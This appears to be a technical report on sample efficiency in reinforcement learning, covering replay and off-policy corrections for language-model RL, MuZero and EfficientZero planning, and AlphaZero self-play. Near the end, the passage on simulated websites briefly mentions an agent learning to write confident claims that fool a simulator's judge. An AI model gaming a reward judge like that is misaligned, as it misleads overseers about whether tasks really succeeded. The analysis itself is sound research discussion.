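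These gains are large, so sparse feedback does hold reinforcement learning back, but they are far smaller than the difference in bits. They may also overstate what denser feedback alone can do, since a stronger teacher passes on knowledge that already took compute to acquire. SRPO avoids this by using the model as its own teacher, with its reflections on the task added to the prompt. Written criticism is another way to get more from each answer. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains the model to predict the critiques its answers receive, which gives it something to learn from even when it almost never succeeds.

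Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth, and that the shortage of information leads to a lack of breadth. According to the blog post, which takes largely the same view, a few bits of relevant information are enough when the model is already close to solving a task, but not when it has to learn something like language from nothing. Developers therefore train models on examples of agent behaviour before reinforcement learning begins, so that some attempts succeed. On this view, the number of samples needed depends heavily on the starting model, and a better pretrained model can reduce it without any change to the algorithm.

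## Reusing old rollouts in language-model training

Generating answers takes about half of language-model training time or more, so training on each answer several times could save a good deal of compute. BBF trained on each step of play about 256 times on average, but most language-model training uses an answer for one or a few updates before discarding it. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to convenience, since the current model can always generate more answers without a resource-intensive outside environment, and partly to the fact that training becomes unstable when old answers don't match the current model.

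### How small differences multiply

The importance ratio of a whole answer is the product of the ratios of its T tokens:

ρ = [π(token 1) / μ(token 1)] × … × [π(token T) / μ(token T)]

where π is the current model and μ the model that generated the answer. If π gives every token a probability just 0.1% higher than μ did, ρ is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2.7 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. For 10,000 tokens it is about 22,000.

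In practice some tokens become more likely and others less, so the differences partly cancel. But the ratios still spread out as answers get longer, and a few answers with large ratios come to dominate the update. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, measure this loss with the effective sample size, the number of answers from the current model that would be as informative as n old ones:

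effective sample size = n / (1 + variance of ρ)

Suppose that the logarithm of each token's ratio varies randomly and independently, with standard deviation σ. The effective sample size is then n × exp(−T × σ²), which leaves these shares of the original sample:

| Typical mismatch per token (σ) | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 2% | 67% | 2% |
| 5% | 8% | practically none |

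With a 2% mismatch, a thousand long, old answers are worth about 18 new ones. Real mismatches aren't independent from token to token, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the loss of useful data grows.

Differences between the generator and trainer software add to the mismatch even when the answers are new. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which sudden increases in this gap contributed to unstable training and collapse under GRPO. Engineers can make the two programs agree more closely, but this slows generation and doesn't help with answers from an older model.

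### What clipping removes

GRPO avoids the long product by weighting each token separately. It uses a rule from PPO, in which a token contributes

min( w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here w is the token's importance ratio, A is the answer's advantage, and the clip function limits w to a range around 1. A common value of ε is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. If a token in a correct answer had a probability of 10% and now has 13%, w is 1.3. The token's contribution stays at 1.2 × A even if its probability rises further, so the token no longer affects the update.

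Clipping works well for a few updates on new answers. With old answers, many tokens may lie outside the clipping range before training on them begins. Rare tokens leave the range first because a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before it is clipped, while one at 90% can never reach a ratio of 1.2, which would put its probability above 100%. Clipping therefore tends to remove the unusual steps in a correct answer from the update.

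Clipping also does little to keep the model close to its earlier version. Ritter and colleagues point out that every ratio is 1 at the first update, so clipping doesn't affect that update, and a single large update can take the model far away. After that, clipping only leaves the affected tokens out of the updates and doesn't pull the model back.

Some asynchronous systems correct for the generator's different probabilities by multiplying the clipped term by a second ratio, the trainer's probability before the update divided by the generator's. This makes the updates noisier, so developers have added further rules, such as deleting tokens with extreme ratios. DeepSeek-V3.2 deletes whole answers that have become unlikely, although they took as much compute to generate as the answers it keeps.

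### GSPO and CISPO

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, uses one ratio for the whole answer but takes its T-th root:

s = [π(answer) / μ(answer)]^(1/T)

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the example with a 0.1% difference per token, s is 1.001 instead of 2.7, and a single token with a ratio of 5 among 1,000 ordinary ones would change s by only 0.16%. GSPO clips whole answers, using a much narrower range because s stays close to 1. *Buffer Matters* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as more stable than GRPO's token ratios, particularly for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks.

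Taking the root makes the correction inexact, though. An answer that has become 2.7 times as likely should count 2.7 times as much, but GSPO gives it a weight of 1.001. When an answer's weight falls outside the clipping range, all of its tokens drop out of the update. GSPO therefore does more to stabilise training on fairly recent answers than to make very old ones useful.

CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced in the same year, keeps token ratios but limits them without removing the token. Each token contributes

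min(w, limit) × A × log π(token)

and the update treats the first factor as a fixed number. ScaleRL uses this rule. The table shows the weight that each rule gives to a token's push on the model, with ε = 0.2 for PPO and an illustrative limit of 2 for CISPO.

| Importance ratio | PPO, correct answer | PPO, wrong answer | CISPO, either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
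| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

With CISPO, the model keeps learning from a token in a correct answer after that token's probability has risen. PPO puts no upper limit on the weight of a token in a wrong answer, so one token that has become much more likely can cause a very large update.

### Learning without importance weights

Ritter and colleagues use the old probabilities in a different way. Their method, OAPL, aims for the highest reward minus β times the KL divergence from μ, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the generator's. This problem has an exact solution π*, in which every answer y with reward r satisfies

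β × ln[π*(y) / μ(y)] = r − V*

V* = β × ln(average of exp(r / β) over μ's answers)

OAPL estimates the baseline, V*, from a group of answers, then trains the current model to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the first equation.

If four answers have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, and β is 1, then V* is ln[(e + 3) / 4] = 0.357. The correct answer's target is 1 − 0.357 = 0.643, so it should become e^0.643 = 1.9 times as likely as under μ. Each wrong answer should become 0.7 times as likely. A model that solved the problem 25% of the time would have a target success rate of about 48%.

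The equation holds for answers from any policy, so old answers remain valid training data. If the correct answer becomes more than 1.9 times as likely, the next update lowers its probability, which clipping wouldn't do. The ratio still covers the whole answer, but only its logarithm enters the update, and the logarithm of 22,000 is only about 10. Mismatches between generator and trainer therefore add up instead of multiplying. They can still matter, since a 0.1% mismatch in the same direction on each of 1,000 tokens shifts the logarithm by 1, which is more than the correct answer's target.

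In the mathematics experiment, Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and gave the generator new weights once every 50 updates. The baseline was GRPO with the second ratio and a lag of at most one update. OAPL reached higher accuracy than the baseline on problems from three 2025 competitions, and its training remained stable when they increased the interval to 100 updates.

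Ritter and colleagues also counted the answers generated for training in a programming experiment. They compared their model with DeepCoder, an open model trained from a 14-billion-parameter model with a modified form of GRPO. They started from the same model and generated eight answers to each of DeepCoder's training problems. They dropped the problems without a correct answer and trained once on the rest. Then they generated new answers to 4,000 of the problems and trained on those answers four times, so the data could be about 400 updates old. Their model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, after about 200,000 answers instead of 650,000.

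If each of the 4,000 problems again had eight answers, training used each answer about 1.5 times on average. Assuming generation takes two thirds of the compute in one-pass training and DeepCoder trained once on each answer, OAPL needed roughly 60% less compute. But some of DeepCoder's answers had a shorter length limit, and counting each of those as half an answer reduces its total to 580,000. Ritter and colleagues also compared their model with the published DeepCoder instead of training both under the same conditions, and they couldn't reproduce its published score of 60.6%. They used the same benchmark to choose the best of four versions of their own model.

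### What replay buffers store

OAPL empties its store whenever the generator gets new weights, so all its stored answers come from one version of the model. Other methods keep answers from several versions, and their developers must decide which answers to store, which to draw and when to drop them. Yang and colleagues describe a range of choices. RLEP adds verified correct answers from earlier runs to every update. ARPO, a method for agents that operate software, adds a stored success to a group of new attempts only when all of them have failed, so that the group contains something to learn from. RePO can draw from all stored answers, or favour those that are recent, earned high rewards or come from groups with varied rewards.

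RePO's results are mixed. Tian and colleagues report that it beats GRPO in some cases. But when Wan and colleagues tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged 50.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for GRPO and 48.9% before training. Both methods generated 677,000 answers, so replay saved no rollouts in this test.

Wan and colleagues' own method, BAPO, builds each batch from these sources:

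- New answers to problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others.
- New answers to problems that the model had solved at most once in eight attempts. The current model retries up to 128 of them every five steps, and BAPO keeps those on which it now does better.
- Stored answers from the last three steps, for problems with intermediate success rates, which fill any remaining places.

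Wan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 12.5% over GRPO, but the gain varies considerably between tasks. On mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average rose from 51.6% to 56.0%, a relative gain of 9%. On a number puzzle, a model of the same size improved from 49.4% to 60.3%, a relative gain of 22%. A 7-billion-parameter model gained only 3% on geometry problems with diagrams.

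Retrying problems, which requires new rollouts, contributed more to these gains than reusing old answers, though both helped. When Wan and colleagues removed the retried problems but kept the stored answers, the score on the number puzzle fell to 47.8%, below GRPO's. When they removed the stored answers instead, it fell to 51.6%, slightly above GRPO's.

### Discounting old answers

Ma and colleagues tested a language-model version of Rainbow's prioritised replay. Their method, FreshPER, stores up to 50,000 complete attempts and draws those with higher priority more often:

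priority = size of the reward × exp(−age / τ)

Age is the number of training steps since the model made the attempt, and τ is usually 500, so an attempt loses half its priority in about 350 steps. When the buffer is full, the attempt with the lowest priority is removed. The exponential form comes from a proof that the effective sample size is at most n × exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence between the two models, and from Ma and colleagues' assumption that this divergence grows steadily with age.

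The experiments used models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and made two replay updates for each update on new attempts. The baseline was REINFORCE++, a simple policy-gradient method without replay. With replay, the best success rate rose from 51% to 74% on questions that require using a search engine, but only from 20.5% to 24.2% on AIME problems. School mathematics left little room for improvement because the model could already do it well.

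Without the discount for age, prioritised replay scored below the baseline on all seven main tasks, though only slightly on one. On the search questions it reached 34%. In Atari, prioritised replay helped greatly without such a discount. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly a language model's policy changes, which means attempts keep their high priorities after they stop being useful.

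FreshPER's results are peak scores, so they don't show how many rollouts it would save at a fixed score. Its extra updates also take compute. If generation takes 70% of the baseline's time, adding two more training passes per rollout raises the total time per rollout to 1.6 times the baseline's. FreshPER would then save compute overall only if it reached the same score with fewer than 62.5% as many rollouts.

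ReFlow, a late-2026 system by Tian and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence of time savings. Replayed answers make up at most half of each batch and are weighted half as much as new ones, and no answer is more than one model version old. In tests on 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, ReFlow reached similar rewards to existing systems in less time on the same number of GPUs. Some of that saving comes from better scheduling. Replay adds little time because it runs when the trainers would otherwise be idle, and their idle time fell from 56% to 16% in one comparison.

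| Method and task | Baseline | Rollouts | Time or compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePO, mathematics | GRPO | Same | About 15% more time | Slightly lower in Wan and colleagues' test |
| OAPL, mathematics | GRPO | No saving reported | No saving reported | Higher |
| OAPL, programming | Published DeepCoder | About 3 times fewer | Roughly 60% less (estimate) | Equal or slightly higher |
| BAPO, mathematics | GRPO | 8% more | 14% more time | Higher |
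| BAPO, number puzzle | GRPO | No saving reported | 11% less time | Higher |
| FreshPER | REINFORCE++ | No saving reported | More per attempt | Higher peak |
| ReFlow | Existing training systems | Fewer per batch | Less time | Comparable |

BAPO saved training time on the number puzzle because its batches were often smaller than GRPO's. Wan and colleagues also compared it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps generating answers until it has enough problems with mixed results. DAPO scored 54.2% on mathematics, close to BAPO's 56.0%, but generated 1.9 million answers to BAPO's 733,000. So whether BAPO saves rollouts depends on the baseline.

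### Counterparts of reanalysis

MuZero Reanalyse runs a newer network over stored games to calculate better training targets without playing new games. Language-model training with verifiable rewards requires less recalculation, because the correctness of a stored final answer doesn't change as the model improves.

A stored advantage goes out of date as the model changes. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, the correct answer's GRPO advantage is +2.65. If the current model solves it six times in eight, a correct answer should get only +0.58, so the stored value is more than four times too high. Correcting it requires an estimate of the current success rate, from either new attempts or a value model. FreshPER can recalculate advantage-based priorities after each training step, but Ma and colleagues' experiments used reward-based priorities, which change only through the discount.

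BAPO's retries of old problems are the best-tested counterpart to reanalysis of old games. After three passes through the training problems, BAPO had improved on 31% of those that the model had initially failed in all eight attempts, compared with 19% for GRPO. Unlike reanalysis, however, retrying requires the model to write every answer again. In the prompt-replay experiments, revisiting old problems sped up early learning but gave no lasting advantage.

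A newer value model could also re-score stored attempts, including unfinished ones. RRL, a method in Yang and colleagues' survey, does something similar. It uses a value model to find promising unfinished solutions from early in training and returns to them later, when the current model explores less. Re-scoring should be most useful where the reward comes from a learned judge, since a better judge can score an old answer differently.

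In games and robotics, researchers have also relabelled failures. If a robot pushes a block to the wrong place, hindsight experience replay stores the attempt as a success at reaching that place. This is harder in mathematics, because a wrong answer to one problem is rarely a sound solution to another. Yang and colleagues compare six replay methods for language models. None relabels failures this way, though one, BTP, learns from programs that pass only some of their tests.

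### How much reuse language models tolerate

| System | Average uses of each sample | Effect of further reuse or older data |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 8 | – |
| BBF | 256 | Scores rose with each increase up to this level |
| OpenAI Five | About 1 | Two or three uses slowed learning; eight could prevent it |
| ReFlow | Up to 2 | Replaying a fixed share of the previous step's answers slowed learning |
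| FreshPER | About 3 | Worse than no replay without the discount for age |
| OAPL, second programming stage | 4 | – |

The figure for FreshPER assumes that replay batches are as large as new ones. Language-model training has so far reused each sample a few times, while training for the best Atari agents reuses each one hundreds of times. The language-model experiments mostly vary the age of the data rather than the number of uses, so they don't establish how many times a sample can usefully be reused.

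How old the data can be depends on the task and the method. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, FreshPER's peak score was 2.3 with τ at 500, 1.5 at 1,000 and −0.9 at 1,500, which was as bad as no discount. On another puzzle, FrozenLake, a τ of 1,000 worked best and 1,500 was nearly as good. Wan and colleagues found that GRPO scored the same on mathematics when the generator received new weights only every five steps. OAPL remained stable with much older data.

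Tian and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which old answers reduce the random error of an update but also introduce a bias. If an update puts weight a on old answers and 1 − a on new ones, its expected squared error is at most

(1 − a)² × (variance of new) + a² × (variance of old + bias²)

With both variances at 1 and a squared bias of 2, the best weight on old answers is 25%, and the error falls from 1 to 0.75. With a squared bias of 20, the best weight is under 5%, and the error falls only to 0.95. A little replay always helps in this model, but the benefit nearly disappears when the answers are very old.

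Atari agents may tolerate more reuse because Q-learning's targets need no importance ratio. Yang and colleagues note that the standard off-policy methods from continuous control, such as SAC, have not been explored for language models, partly because each update would have to pass through a second very large network. BBF's resets are also hard to copy because random weights would erase what a language model learned in pretraining. However, Ma and colleagues mention a 2025 method, LoRR, that uses some form of reset to allow more replay.

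OAPL already partly resembles value learning. Ritter and colleagues point out that its log ratio acts as an estimate of the advantage under the best policy, so the language model itself serves as a value network.

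## Learned models and planning, from MuZero and EfficientZero to language models

An agent can also learn a model of the game, which predicts what its actions will lead to, and use it to judge actions it hasn't tried. EfficientZero, one such model-based agent, was the first to beat the human tester's median score after only two hours of play. BBF later did about as well without planning ahead, so it's unclear how much of EfficientZero's gain came from planning. With language models, by contrast, the rules for producing text are already known exactly.

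### How MuZero plans without knowing the rules

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which matched AlphaZero at board games although nobody had programmed the rules into its search. It uses three networks:

- The representation network turns recent observations into a hidden state, a set of numbers that stands for the current situation.
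- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction network takes a hidden state and gives a probability for each action (the policy) and the expected return (the value).

The hidden state only has to support good predictions of rewards, values and actions. It doesn't need enough information to redraw the screen, so it can leave out anything that doesn't affect play.

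Before each action, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which in Atari consists of 50 simulations. A simulation starts from the current hidden state and follows a path of possible actions until it reaches one that the search hasn't tried. The dynamics network predicts the result and the prediction network estimates its value. The search then updates Q, the average return found so far, for every action along the path. At each point on the way down it chooses the action with the highest value of

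Q(a) + 1.25 × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a)

where P is the policy's probability for the action, and Q is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. (The full formula has another term, which is negligible in searches this short.) The second part favours actions that the policy likes and the search has rarely tried.

Suppose the policy gives left a probability of 80% and right 20%, but the simulated returns average 0.3 for left and 0.6 for right throughout the search. After 16 visits, 9 to left and 7 to right, left scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and right scores 0.6 + 0.125 = 0.725, so the next simulation goes right. Right ends up with about 31 of the 50 visits, so the search raises its probability from 20% to 62%.

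These visit shares become the training target for the policy. The value target is the discounted sum of the next ten real rewards and the search's value estimate for the situation after them, and the reward target is the real reward. MuZero learns by running a stored sequence of five real actions through its dynamics network and reducing the errors in all three predictions at each step. A better policy improves the next search, which then produces better targets.

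To test whether the search mattered, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the same network on Ms. Pac-Man with Q-learning and no search. It learned more slowly than the version with search and reached a much lower final score. With search, even six simulations per move were enough for effective learning, though that is fewer than the game's eight possible actions.

### Reanalyse

A stored search result goes out of date as the networks improve, so Reanalyse reruns the search on old positions with the latest networks. Ordinary replay makes several updates towards the same target. The new policy target also avoids the off-policy problem, since it depends only on the new search, not on what the agent did next. But the value target still includes rewards that followed from an older policy's actions.

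The 2019 version of MuZero with Reanalyse used new policy targets in 80% of its updates. It drew each stored position twice on average, compared with 0.1 times in the version for unlimited data. After 200 million frames per game, its median score was 731%, compared with 431% for LASER, the best model-free agent in the comparison. The version for unlimited data reached 2,041% but used 20 billion frames.

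*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) then varied the share of targets that came from old positions, keeping the total number of searches and updates constant.

| Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1,332% | 4,094% |
| 200 million | 1,006% | 2,856% |
| 20 million | 127% | 451% |

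The first tenfold cut in play lowered the median score by only a quarter, but the second lowered the remaining score by seven eighths. At 20 million frames, 99.5% of the training targets came from reanalysis. Neither cut reduced computation, because the agent replaced each search it no longer ran during play with a search on a stored position.

The same agent could learn entirely from recordings of DQN's play, and this experiment separates the benefit of search during training from its benefit during play. With DQN's own performance set at 100%, a policy that imitated the recorded actions scored 54%. A policy trained on search results scored 203% when it played without search and 265% with it. So most of the benefit of planning came from training the network on search results.

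### EfficientZero's three changes

MuZero does poorly with very little data. In tests by Ye and colleagues, its median score on Atari 100k was 22.7%, even with Reanalyse and the same settings as their agent, EfficientZero. EfficientZero adds three things to MuZero.

The first is a self-supervised consistency loss, a training signal that doesn't depend on rewards. After a real action, the representation network computes a hidden state from the new screen image, and training moves the dynamics network's prediction towards that state. The hidden state has at least several hundred numbers, while a reward is a single number and often zero, so the model gets far more training signal from each step. Ye and colleagues trained a separate network to redraw the screen from the predicted states, and it could recover the basic picture only if the agent had used the consistency loss.

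The second change reduces the effect of errors in predicting when a reward arrives. In Pong, a player who stays still will clearly miss the ball, but the exact step at which the point is lost is hard to predict. MuZero predicts a reward for each step and adds them up, while EfficientZero directly predicts the running total, which Ye and colleagues call the value prefix. If the point is lost on step 12 and the model predicts it on step 13, two of the individual rewards are wrong, but the total over 20 steps is still right. In a test on fixed data from Pong, predicting individual rewards gave smaller errors than predicting the total on the training data, but much larger errors on new data.

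The third change corrects old value targets. EfficientZero uses five real rewards for recent data, and one fewer for every 30,000 updates since the agent collected the data, with a minimum of one. It estimates the rest of the return by running a new search from the state after the last of those rewards. In the game Up N Down, this correction reduced the average error of the targets from 0.657 to 0.569.

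| Agent on Atari 100k | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 190.4% | 116.0% |
| Without correction of old targets | 147.5% | 83.6% |
| Without the value prefix | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without the consistency loss | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| MuZero | 56.2% | 22.7% |

The consistency loss clearly matters most, but the exact size of each effect is uncertain. Ye and colleagues report that EfficientZero averaged about 25,600 points on Asterix in one set of runs and 6,200 in another. Single runs in the first set ranged from 15,000 to 43,000.

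Ye and colleagues report that EfficientZero trains in seven hours per game on four GPUs, slightly less than the 8.5 hours given earlier. MuZero's full Atari runs used 40 TPUs for 12 hours, but for far more play. Reanalysis takes up most of EfficientZero's computation. Each of its 120,000 updates uses a batch of 256 stored sequences, and 99% of the policy targets come from new searches. Even counting only the first position in each sequence, that is about 300 searches on old positions for every real step of play.

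### What EfficientZero V2 added

The original search needs a short list of possible actions, so it can't directly handle a robot joint that can turn by any amount. In EfficientZero V2, Wang and colleagues solved this by sampling a limited set of actions to search, some from the current policy and others from a flattened version of it that makes unusual actions more likely. The search concentrates its simulations on the most promising of these actions. With 8 simulations, it beat an earlier tree search for continuous control that used 50.

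EfficientZero V2 also replaces most value targets for old data with the average value found in a new search, so the targets no longer depend on rewards collected by an older policy. Early in training, and for recent data, it still uses real rewards because the model's errors would do more harm than slightly outdated data. It beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks across Atari and continuous control. TD-MPC2, which scored slightly higher on control from state inputs, predicts 9,216 hidden states to plan each action, compared with 32 for EfficientZero V2.

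The improvement over EfficientZero was uneven, however. The new agent more than doubled EfficientZero's score on Asterix but scored zero on Freeway, where EfficientZero had scored 21.8, not far below the human tester.

### Learning from imagined experience

A learned model can also generate extra experience for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to train on. SimPLe did this by predicting screen images. MBPO, from *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), applies the idea to simulated robots. It starts from real situations in the replay buffer, predicts the next few steps under the current policy, and trains SAC on the results. MBPO learned substantially faster than other model-based methods of the time and matched the final performance of the best model-free ones. Its advantage over model-free methods lasted until REDQ, which is model-free, roughly matched model-based agents of this kind.

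The Dreamer agents instead simulate future steps in hidden states. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* describes DreamerV3's model as combining a deterministic part, which carries information forward from earlier steps, with a random part, which represents what the agent can't predict. Unlike MuZero's model, it learns partly by reconstructing the screen. The policy and value networks train only on sequences the model generates from stored situations, according to *MuDreamer* (2024).

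On Atari 100k, DreamerV3's median score was about twice MuZero's and more than three times SimPLe's. In control from pixels, its average score was 22% higher than that of the model-free agent DrQ-v2 with equal data. DreamerV3 also used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, which avoids the trial runs that tuning would take. Benchmark sample counts leave out those runs. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples.

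### When model errors cancel the gain

Small prediction errors build up over a long imagined sequence. If the model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all five steps of a five-step sequence are correct in 90% of cases, but all 15 steps of a 15-step sequence are correct in only 74%. Wang and colleagues suspect that this makes DreamerV3's 15-step imagined sequences too long.

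Training makes the problem worse because the policy learns to seek out whatever the model overrates. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can gain speed by falling forwards, a policy trained on those predictions will learn to fall. MBPO limits this by keeping its imagined sequences short and often restarting them from real situations. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) argues that short sequences can't eliminate the problem. A learned model therefore helps when it predicts the results of untried actions well enough that training on its predictions improves the policy more than further training on real steps.

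MuZero's results suggest that model errors limited its planning in Atari. In Go, where the learned model performed as well as the exact rules, MuZero kept improving with more search during play. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations, and MuZero played well with only one.

Planning further ahead doesn't always help during training either. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) replaced tree search with a one-step estimate of how much better each action is than the policy's average. When both methods learned from recorded Atari games, the one-step method scored 43% higher. It also reached a normalised score of 150% in one hour, while tree search took 17.8 hours. Tree search needs an accurate model and many simulations, and the recordings may contain too few examples of the actions it considers.

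### Whether planning was needed

BBF reached about the same interquartile mean as EfficientZero on Atari 100k without tree search, and used far less computation. Planning therefore wasn't necessary for human-level scores after two hours of play, and MuZero's 22.7% shows that it wasn't sufficient either.

EfficientZero and BBF both depend heavily on predicting their own future representations. Without its consistency loss, EfficientZero falls to a median of 34%, below the 42% of SPR, a model-free agent that uses a similar loss. With so little data, learning to predict the next hidden state seems to have helped more than searching through those predictions.

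Planning may still help when combined with good predictions. EfficientZero V2 outscores BBF with a smaller network and fewer updates per step, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to its learned model and search. But the two agents also differ in network design, resets and value targets, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of planning. A fair test would add tree search to BBF, or remove it from EfficientZero V2, while keeping total computation the same.

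### Text already has a perfect model

In Yang and colleagues' mapping of text generation to reinforcement learning, the result of each action is known exactly. A language model is therefore more like AlphaZero, which is given the exact rules of its game, than MuZero, which has to learn them. It can try any continuation by writing it, so a learned dynamics network would add nothing.

A language model lacks an estimate of whether a half-finished answer will turn out to be correct. MuZero's value network estimates the eventual outcome from a game position, so the natural counterpart is a network that estimates a partial solution's chance of success. Reanalysis would then mean running new searches from old partial answers. In Atari, reanalysis reduced the amount of play needed but not the computation. For a language model, search consists largely of generating text, which could easily cancel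 the saving from needing fewer new answers.

### Tree search over reasoning

Searching over single tokens would take a lot of compute. With 50 simulations per token and one model pass per simulation, writing one answer would take about as many passes as writing 50 answers without search. An automatic check could give each of those 50 answers an exact reward, while the search would depend on estimated values. GRPO, which samples groups of complete answers, already does something like a very shallow search.

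Search has more to offer on problems that the model almost never solves in one attempt, provided that something can recognise a good partial solution. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and a single wrong step spoils the answer. Only one complete attempt in 1,024 then succeeds. If a judge checks each step and the model rewrites rejected ones, the cost depends mainly on how often the judge accepts a wrong step:

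| Wrong steps accepted | Final answers correct | Text generated per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| All (no judge) | 0.1% | 1,024 answers' worth |
| 90% | 0.16% | about 650 |
| 10% | 39% | about 5 |
| None | 100% | 2 |

The table assumes that the judge never rejects a correct step and leaves out the compute needed to run it. Depending on how good the judge is, it could reduce the compute needed to solve such problems only slightly or by a factor of hundreds.

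DeepSeek tried tree search while developing R1 and reported it as an unsuccessful attempt. The developers had the model divide its answers into reasoning steps, searched over those steps using a value model, and trained both models on the answers they found. They planned to repeat this so that each round of search would improve the next, as in AlphaZero. But text has far more possible continuations than chess, and when they limited how far the search could expand from each point, the model tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model that could judge individual steps reliably. They concluded that search could improve answers when the model is used, but that getting a model to improve repeatedly through its own searches remained difficult.

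The value model is a weak point partly because good training labels take a lot of human work or computation to produce. One option is to pay people to mark each step of a solution, as Lightman and colleagues did for the PRM800K dataset. Other methods in Yang and colleagues' survey complete the solution several times from each step and count how often the final answer is correct. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight completions per step means generating about as much text as 36 complete answers. The labels are also noisy. If the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from eight attempts has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so it can't reliably distinguish a 50% chance from a 60% one. Zhang and colleagues, whom the survey also cites, found that labels made this way were often worse than human ones, and proposed combining the two.

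The survey describes a method by Guan and colleagues that runs repeated rounds of tree search and uses the results to train a model to prefer better steps over worse ones, rather than to give each step a precise score. This should be easier to learn, and it is enough for choosing which step to try next. The work suggests that DeepSeek's difficulties came at least partly from its particular design and don't rule out search as a source of training targets. It doesn't establish that search improves a model more than using the same computation for ordinary answers and GRPO updates.

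### Simulated tools, users and websites

Learned dynamics become useful again when a language model acts on something outside its own text. An agent that fills in web forms can't tell from its own output what the next page will contain. A second language model can simulate the website by writing the page that would probably appear after each action, and the agent can train on these simulated pages. The same approach can simulate a customer or a search engine.

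A learned simulator is more useful for some of these than for others. A program interpreter is already exact and usually quick, so there is little reason to replace it. Websites can be slow, and some actions on them, such as placing an order, can't be repeated freely. The main advantage of simulating users is that a conversation can restart from the same point. GRPO needs several attempts at the same problem, but a real customer can't have the same conversation 16 times without remembering the earlier ones.

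However, generating the simulator's text also takes computation. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions of 200 tokens each, and every resulting page has 1,000 tokens. The agent writes 4,000 tokens and the simulator 20,000, so if both models are the same size, generating an episode takes six times as much computation as generating the agent's part alone. With a simulator one tenth the size, it takes only 1.5 times as much. Simulation can thus save real interactions while increasing total computation.

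Errors build up here as they do in MBPO. If 98% of simulated pages are correct, only two thirds of 20-page episodes contain no mistake. Starting from a recorded real page and simulating the next three raises the share of episodes without a mistake to 94%, but the agent gets no practice at completing the whole task.

The reward is harder to protect from exploitation. On a real system, a program can check whether the order exists or the tests pass. A full simulator also has to judge whether the task succeeded, which brings back the kind of exploitable judge that DeepSeek avoided. An agent could learn to write confident claims that the simulator accepts but that would have no effect on a real website. Regular tests in the real environment would reveal this, so a simulator can reduce the number of real interactions but can't safely replace them all.

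## Board games: cutting the compute cost of self-play

AlphaZero runs its neural network hundreds of times to choose each move of its training games, so nearly all of its compute goes to producing data. This makes it the game-playing program most like a language model that generates its own answers. After AlphaZero, the compute needed for top-level Go fell by a factor of about 50 in the best-measured comparison.

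### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move (the policy p) and an expected result v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training starts from random weights and repeats four steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search of 800 simulations, much like MuZero's, but with the exact rules instead of a learned model.
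2. It records the share of the search that went to each move, π, and chooses its move in proportion to those shares.
3. At the end of the game, it labels every position with the result z.
4. The trainer updates the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c × (sum of squared weights)

The first term trains the network to predict results. If it valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term shifts the policy towards the moves the search rated highly, and the third discourages large weights. As with MuZero, imitating the search improves the policy, which makes the next search stronger.

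Each simulation that reaches a new position needs one forward pass through the network. At 800 simulations per move, choosing a move takes up to 800 passes, while training once on the resulting position takes the equivalent of about three. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs for self-play and 64 second-generation TPUs for training, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

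Because generating games takes far more compute than training on them, reusing data adds little to the total. Under the rollout cost model given earlier, making four training passes per position instead of one saves compute if it reduces the number of games by just over 1%. The reduction would have to be much larger for a language model.

### From AlphaGo Zero to KataGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, was the first of these programs to reach superhuman Go without training on human games. ELF OpenGo is Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which takes less compute to train.

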